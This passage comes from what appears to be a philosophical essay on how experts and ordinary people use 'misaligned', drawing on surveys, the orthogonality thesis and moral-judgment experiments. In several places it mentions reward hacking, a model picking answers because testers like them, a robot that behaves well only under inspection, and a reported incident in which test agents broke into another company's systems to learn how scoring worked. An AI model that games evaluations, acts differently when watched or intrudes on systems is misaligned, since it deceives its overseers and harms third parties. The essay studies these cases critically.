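Much expert usage of "misaligned" is close to "faulty". *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) treats misalignment as a general name for many problems, including harmful side effects, biased programs and "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing what its designer wanted. A program that ranks job applicants can be biased without any motive, because its makers trained it on biased records. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, includes among misaligned systems some chatbots that ended up promoting abusive content after people online could talk to them freely. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues note that people in AI safety often call models "misaligned" with human values when describing very different harms, from toxic speech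 to agents' unauthorized actions.

Even the basic alignment problem can be stated without mentioning an AI's motives. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of researchers about Stuart Russell's version of the problem, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of those who answered, 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. The potato company asked Jarvis for potatoes and got both potatoes and polluted wells. On Russell's account, that is a failure of alignment whatever Jarvis intended.

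Still, a fault usually makes a machine worse at its job, whereas a misaligned machine can be extremely good at doing the wrong one. If Jarvis's arm seized up and the fertilizer spilled into a stream, most engineers would call the robot broken, not misaligned, even though it didn't do what it should. A behavioural definition of alignment has to exclude such failures of ability. The obvious way is to ask what the robot was trying to do, but that brings back the motives the definition was meant to avoid.

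"Misaligned" also differs from "betrayed". Betrayal requires earlier trust or shared membership, but a system can be misaligned from the moment it is switched on. A traitor must also have been able to stay loyal, whereas a system that pursues the wrong aim is misaligned even if it couldn't have done otherwise. So even the motivational definition requires only that a system have aims, and these may be aims in a thin sense, perhaps the sense in which people say that a robot "knew" something.

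Some researchers apply "aligned" and "misaligned" to answers instead of systems. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses a test in which each question has an "aligned choice" and a "misaligned choice". One question concerns a change that would remove "one nine" of reliability from a system whose errors could be catastrophic. Going from 99.99% to 99.9%, for example, makes failures ten times as frequent. The aligned choice is to refer the decision to human reviewers. A model could choose that answer for any reason, including having learned that testers like it.

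*Position* (2026), whose full title calls for alignment methods that "mirror human reasoning", also suggests judging alignment by how a system reasons. Its survey questions describe AI systems that make life-or-death decisions, such as who receives a kidney. One system reasons much as the respondent would want to with enough time and information, while another reasons in a fundamentally different way. Both could choose the same patient, so a test of behaviour might not distinguish them. But the first system could reason as a caring person would without sharing that person's concern for patients.

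None of the experiments described so far tested how ordinary people apply the word "misaligned". The evidence is indirect and comes from how they use words such as "lied", "intended" and "betrayed".

### Using a word easily and using it correctly

People readily apply some agent words to machines. Most of Kneer's participants said that the robot receptionist had lied, and they would presumably understand someone who said that a robot had the wrong aims. Anyone who thinks such talk is nonsense has to explain why people find it easy and why they use it selectively. People denied, for example, that the simplest Jarvis knew about the health risk.

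People can use a word easily and still be wrong. For centuries, people called whales fish and understood each other well. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) provides an example closer to AI. Its nine preregistered studies, with nearly 4,000 participants in Britain, tested whether people expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral.

Many AI safety researchers would say that people shouldn't expect intelligence to make an AI moral. Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong defended the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal. Armstrong compares the opposite view to wondering how strong a chess computer must become before it starts giving food to the poor. The thesis is about what is possible, so it could be true even if intelligent systems usually turn out to be moral in practice.

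In one of the studies, participants read about either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI, whose intelligence experts had found to be extremely high or very low. Participants expected both the man and the system to be more moral when they were described as highly intelligent (partial eta squared 0.11).

Participants might have meant only that an intelligent AI understands moral rules better, which would be reasonable to expect. Myers and Everett therefore defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and asked separately about moral competence and moral motivation. Moral competence covered knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an act was wrong. Moral motivation covered concern to avoid harm, willingness to help others, and fairness.

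Participants rated either a man, Tom, or a machine, OmegaAI, with very low intelligence, then rated the same one again after reading that a breakthrough had made it superhumanly intelligent. Ratings of moral competence rose by about 2.4 points on a seven-point scale. Ratings of moral motivation rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and, on the reported figures, by about 1.75 for OmegaAI. In the last study, participants stated directly how far the breakthrough would change each quality. They again expected moral motivation to rise, but by about the same amount for Tom and OmegaAI. The evidence that people expect greater intelligence to bring more moral motivation is therefore stronger than the evidence that they expect this more of AI than of humans.

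In a pilot study, Myers and Everett had some people read that experts expected AI to surpass the most intelligent human, and others that it would never match us. The first group gave future AI a mean morality rating of 3.20 out of 7, and the second gave it 2.57. Both ratings are below the midpoint, and both groups expected AI to be less moral than a human, so these results don't show that people regard intelligent AI as good. The first group also trusted future AI more (3.80 against 3.26) and thought it more dangerous (5.08 against 4.05).

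One of the three questions about motivation is also ambiguous. It asked how fair OmegaAI was, including how motivated it was to be unbiased and impartial. A participant could rate a calculator as highly impartial because it has no favourites, without thinking that it cares about justice. The other two questions, about concern to avoid harm and motivation to help, are harder to read this way.

Myers and Everett say that even if the public rejected the orthogonality thesis outright, that wouldn't settle whether it is true. Socrates held that nobody does wrong knowingly, and some philosophers think that anyone who fully grasps a moral reason will be moved by it. If they are right, people's expectation about intelligent machines has some merit. But a survey can't show that they are right or that a particular robot has aims.

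Ordinary usage partly determines what would have to be true of the robot for a description to fit. If people who say "it aimed at a high yield" mean only that the robot's behaviour was organized to produce one, Jarvis may well have had an aim. If they mean that it felt a desire for potatoes, it probably didn't. Experimenters can find out which meaning people have in mind, but only a study of the machine could show whether the description fits.

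### One program in two towns

People may also judge a machine's intentions by how its actions turn out, as they do with the chairman. If so, anyone who defines alignment by what a system intends could judge two identical systems differently because their actions turned out differently.

In an invented case, a bakery chain uses a program to plan its vans' night routes. The program has a single aim, which is to spend as little on fuel as possible. The chain installs the same version in two towns. In Ashby, the cheapest new route takes the vans past a care home, where they wake the residents. In Milton, the cheapest new route takes them away from the street where the care home stands, and the residents sleep better. The program predicts the noise correctly in both towns and gives it no weight:

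cost of a route = price of fuel + 0 × noise

Suppose evaluators call a system misaligned if it intentionally does something people would reject. If they judge the program as people judge the chairman, most will say it intentionally woke the residents of Ashby but did not intentionally help the residents of Milton. They will then call it misaligned in Ashby and find nothing wrong in Milton. Yet the program and its aim are the same in both places, and if the bakery in Milton moves to another street, the vans may start waking people there too.

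The evaluators could reply that the two towns gave them different evidence. A program that cared about sleep would probably have avoided the noisy route in Ashby, but it would have taken the same route as the indifferent one in Milton. Suppose that evaluators can't see how the program weighs noise and think it equally likely to be considerate or indifferent. An indifferent program always takes the cheapest route, while a considerate one takes a cheap but noisy route one time in ten. After seeing the route, they should put the probability that the program is indifferent at:

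Ashby: (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91

Milton: (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.50

This is a good defence of treating a bad side effect as a warning. But once the evaluators have seen the zero in the formula, they know that the program is indifferent in both towns, and they learn nothing more about it from the side effect. Participants in Knobe's experiment were in the same position, because the chairman said he didn't care. If evaluators who know about the zero still give different verdicts, the difference must come from how they use the word "intentionally".

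Defining alignment by a program's aims avoids part of the problem. A program that should care about residents but doesn't lacks that aim in both towns, so it counts as misaligned in both. But Pettit and Knobe found the same asymmetry with "desire" and "in favor of", so people may apply "aim" unevenly too. It is safer to ask evaluators what the program would do if the noise doubled or the street plan changed, because they can test their answers.

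All this assumes that people show the side-effect effect when they judge software, and researchers have hardly tested whether they do. If people don't show it with software such as a route planner, the effect is less of a problem there for evaluators who define alignment by intent than it is with a machine that people judge as they judge the chairman.

### Motive words in an incident report

Experts also use motive words to explain what an AI system did. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported on an incident in which AI agents OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to METR, the main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scoring worked, rather than stealing the answers.

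A reader can learn from a description of the agents' goals without believing that they had an inner life. If they were after the scoring method, we would expect them to have searched for the scoring program and stopped examining it once they understood it. If they were after the answers, we would expect them to have copied the answers when they had the chance. Investigators can check these predictions against records of what the agents did, much as detectives work out what a burglar wanted from what he searched and what he left alone. This is a practical use of the intentional stance, and it doesn't settle whether the agents deserve blame.

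Incident reports may be biased, because investigators are usually called in only when something has gone wrong, and harm may make people more likely to see a purpose behind an action. METR's statement seems less exposed to this bias than most, because it compares two possible purposes behind the same break-in. The harm was the same on either explanation, so it gives little reason to prefer one. A report that said only that the agents "intended to attack" a company would be more open to suspicion of this bias.

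### What an AI should do and what a person should do

Evaluators could try to avoid these difficulties by ignoring motives and asking only whether a system does what it should. They would then need to know what it should do, and people don't always want the same from an AI as from a human. In *The Hard Problem of AI Alignment* (2025), Kneer and Viehoff call such differences value forks. Chen and Xie report in *The Alignment Target Problem* (2026) that Kneer and Viehoff found one in stories about scarce resources. People said more often of an AI than of a human that it should choose fairness over the greatest total benefit.

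For example, a region might have 100 doses of a medicine. If all of them go to the city hospital, 60 patients will recover. If the city hospital and an island hospital get 50 doses each, 50 patients will recover. Someone who holds humans and AIs to different standards might let a human official send everything to the city but want an AI to divide the doses equally. An AI trained to copy the best human officials would then do what a person should do in its place, but not what people want from an AI.

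*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the language models it tested mostly put efficiency before fairness when dividing resources, unless researchers explicitly asked them to be fair. Humans often prefer more equal outcomes, and GPT-4o came closer to the human pattern than the other models did. If people expect even more fairness from a machine than from one another, comparing these models with humans understates how far they were from what people wanted. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may behave differently.

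Kneer and Viehoff think value forks are unlikely in standard trolley problems, where most people already favour saving the larger number. Chen and Xie's experiment supports this. They gave 1,002 American adults the story of the runaway mine train. Some judged a repairman, some judged a robot, some judged the same robot after reading that the company's engineers had programmed it, and some judged the engineers for programming it. The table shows how many approved of diverting the train towards the single miner.

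| Whom or what participants judged | Diverting is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People gave similar answers about the repairman and the robot. But when the story mentioned the engineers, the share who thought the robot should divert the train fell by about 10 percentage points (*p* = 0.008). The robot's situation and options were the same in both versions, and every reader presumably knew that people program robots. Whether people think a machine's behaviour is right may therefore depend on whether something reminds them of its makers.

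Chen and Xie conclude that people hold AI designers to stricter rules than they do people or machines on the scene. The evidence is stronger for the comparison with machines. The engineers' figure for what should happen was 13 points below the robot's (*p* = 0.001) but only 8 points below the repairman's (*p* = 0.058).

The researchers suggest that participants may object either to turning a tragic exception into a standing rule or to giving a machine such a decision at all. Participants' written comments only partly fit the second explanation. Of those who judged the programmed robot, 12.4% mainly objected that a robot shouldn't make life-or-death decisions, compared with 7.6% of those who read about the robot alone. The figure was only 5.6% among those who judged the engineers, although this group was the least willing to have the train diverted. A language model sorted the comments, and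 Chen and Xie treat the results as tentative.

Even one person's judgments about what an AI should do can conflict. Of the 1,002 participants, 89 said that diverting the train was impermissible but that it should happen anyway. By their judgments, a robot that diverted the train would be aligned if "aligned" meant doing what it should, but misaligned if it meant doing only what is permissible.

Developers therefore have at least three possible standards: what a person should do, what a machine should do, and what a designer should make a machine do. A survey can show where these differ, but not which one developers should use. Kim (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, warns against the naturalistic fallacy, which here means inferring that something is good from the fact that people value it. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits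 of AI Value Alignment*, add that where people reasonably disagree, collecting the public's moral judgments doesn't give an AI's answers enough justification or political legitimacy. For example, a third of Chen and Xie's participants thought it impermissible to divert the train, and being in the minority gives them no reason to change their minds.

LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on ‘benchmarking’ AI ethics*, prefer to speak of an AI's "values" rather than its "ethics", because the word "values" makes people ask whose values they are. Similarly, calling a system "aligned" is incomplete until somebody says with whom, and for what kind of decision.

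### Promises about machines

Chen and Xie's participants changed their answers when a story mentioned engineers, and many Replika users blamed the company, Luka, rather than the chatbot. Researchers should therefore be careful about treating complaints of betrayal as evidence that a system is misaligned. Whether a user is right to complain that Luka broke its promises doesn't depend on the chatbot's goals. From Luka's point of view, the filtered Replika may have been better aligned than before, because it now refused the requests the company wanted it to refuse.

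But some promises are about what a system aims at. A company might sell a shopping assistant as "working only for you" while training it to favour shops that pay the company a commission. A customer who finds out will rightly accuse the company of breaking its promise, but to prove her case she has to show that the training steered the assistant's recommendations towards the commission. If the assistant recommended those shops only because its price list was out of date, it was a poor product but wasn't disloyal. Her accusation against the company therefore depends on a claim about the system's alignment, in something like the motivational sense.

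A company can also raise such expectations without promising anything. In the pilot study by Myers and Everett, people who read only that AI would become extremely intelligent trusted it more and expected it to be more moral. Some customers may therefore take an advertisement that mentions only intelligence as an assurance of good will. The effect on trust was modest (*d* = 0.40), and the text was about AI in general, so the effect of a real advertisement is uncertain. But if customers do read advertisements this way, a company could disappoint them badly and still truthfully say that it had never promised good will.

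### Who decides what "aligned" means

Researchers may object that "alignment" is their own technical term, which they can define as they like. Physicists, for example, define work as force multiplied by the distance moved in the direction of the force. On this definition, a traveller who stands holding a heavy suitcase for an hour does no work on it, and her tired arms don't make the definition wrong. If AI researchers can define "misaligned" just as freely, it doesn't matter to them how other people use "intended" and "betrayed".

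The comparison is only partly fair, because the physicist's definition replaces an ordinary word with measurable quantities, whereas definitions of alignment use other ordinary words, such as "should", "aims", "wants" and "values". An evaluator deciding whether a model aimed at the wrong thing will rely on what she normally means by aiming, unless somebody gives her a different test. The difference between Ashby and Milton can then return, even though the researchers defined their term.

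The objection has more force when researchers supply a test. *Alignment Pretraining* applies its labels to particular answers, so a grader doesn't have to judge the model's intentions. Carro and Lagnado distinguish misuse from misalignment by asking who chose to hack the bank, which is usually easier to find out than what the AI wanted. But such definitions leave out some of the things that worry people, such as a robot that behaves well only while an inspector is watching.

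Courts would face the problem more directly. Suppose a contract requires a developer to pay compensation for "misaligned behaviour" and doesn't define the phrase. Judges often give undefined words their ordinary meaning, but this phrase hardly has one outside engineering. They could ask expert witnesses, who might disagree. A biased program for ranking job applicants is misaligned in the broad sense of *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, but an expert who thinks a misaligned system must have a wrong aim might not call it that. If the case depended on what the system "intended", jurors would probably use the word as they do in everyday life, with any tendency they have to see more intention behind a bad result than behind a good one.

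The public can misunderstand the word "aligned" even when a company uses it carefully. Myers and Everett point out that training a model on people's ratings of its answers produces behaviour that people approve of, but not necessarily any concern for human welfare. Their participants nevertheless expected a more capable AI to care more about people. A company may correctly call a model "aligned", meaning only that it passed certain tests, and still mislead some readers into thinking that the model cares about them.

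What people write about AI may affect AI systems, because language models learn from large amounts of text. *Alignment Pretraining* argues, in the words of its full title, that "AI Discourse Causes Self-Fulfilling (Mis)alignment". If that is right, public talk about treacherous machines could influence how later models behave, however researchers define alignment.

These are reasons for researchers to consider how others will understand them, but not for leaving the final decision to the public. On one view, a definition is good if it serves the goals and interests of the people who use it. Richardson (2024) argues that moral and political values can also matter in deciding which concepts we ought to use, including values we don't hold. Suppose that calling a product "misaligned" led people to blame the machine and excuse the company that released it too early. That would be a reason not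 to use the word this way, even if the researchers who used it didn't care who got the blame.

By the same reasoning, common usage can be wrong too. If people label identical programs differently because one happened to wake the residents of a care home, researchers have good grounds to correct that usage rather than adopt it. They could first state what a system did, what its training rewarded and who chose the harmful step, and then say whether they call it misaligned.
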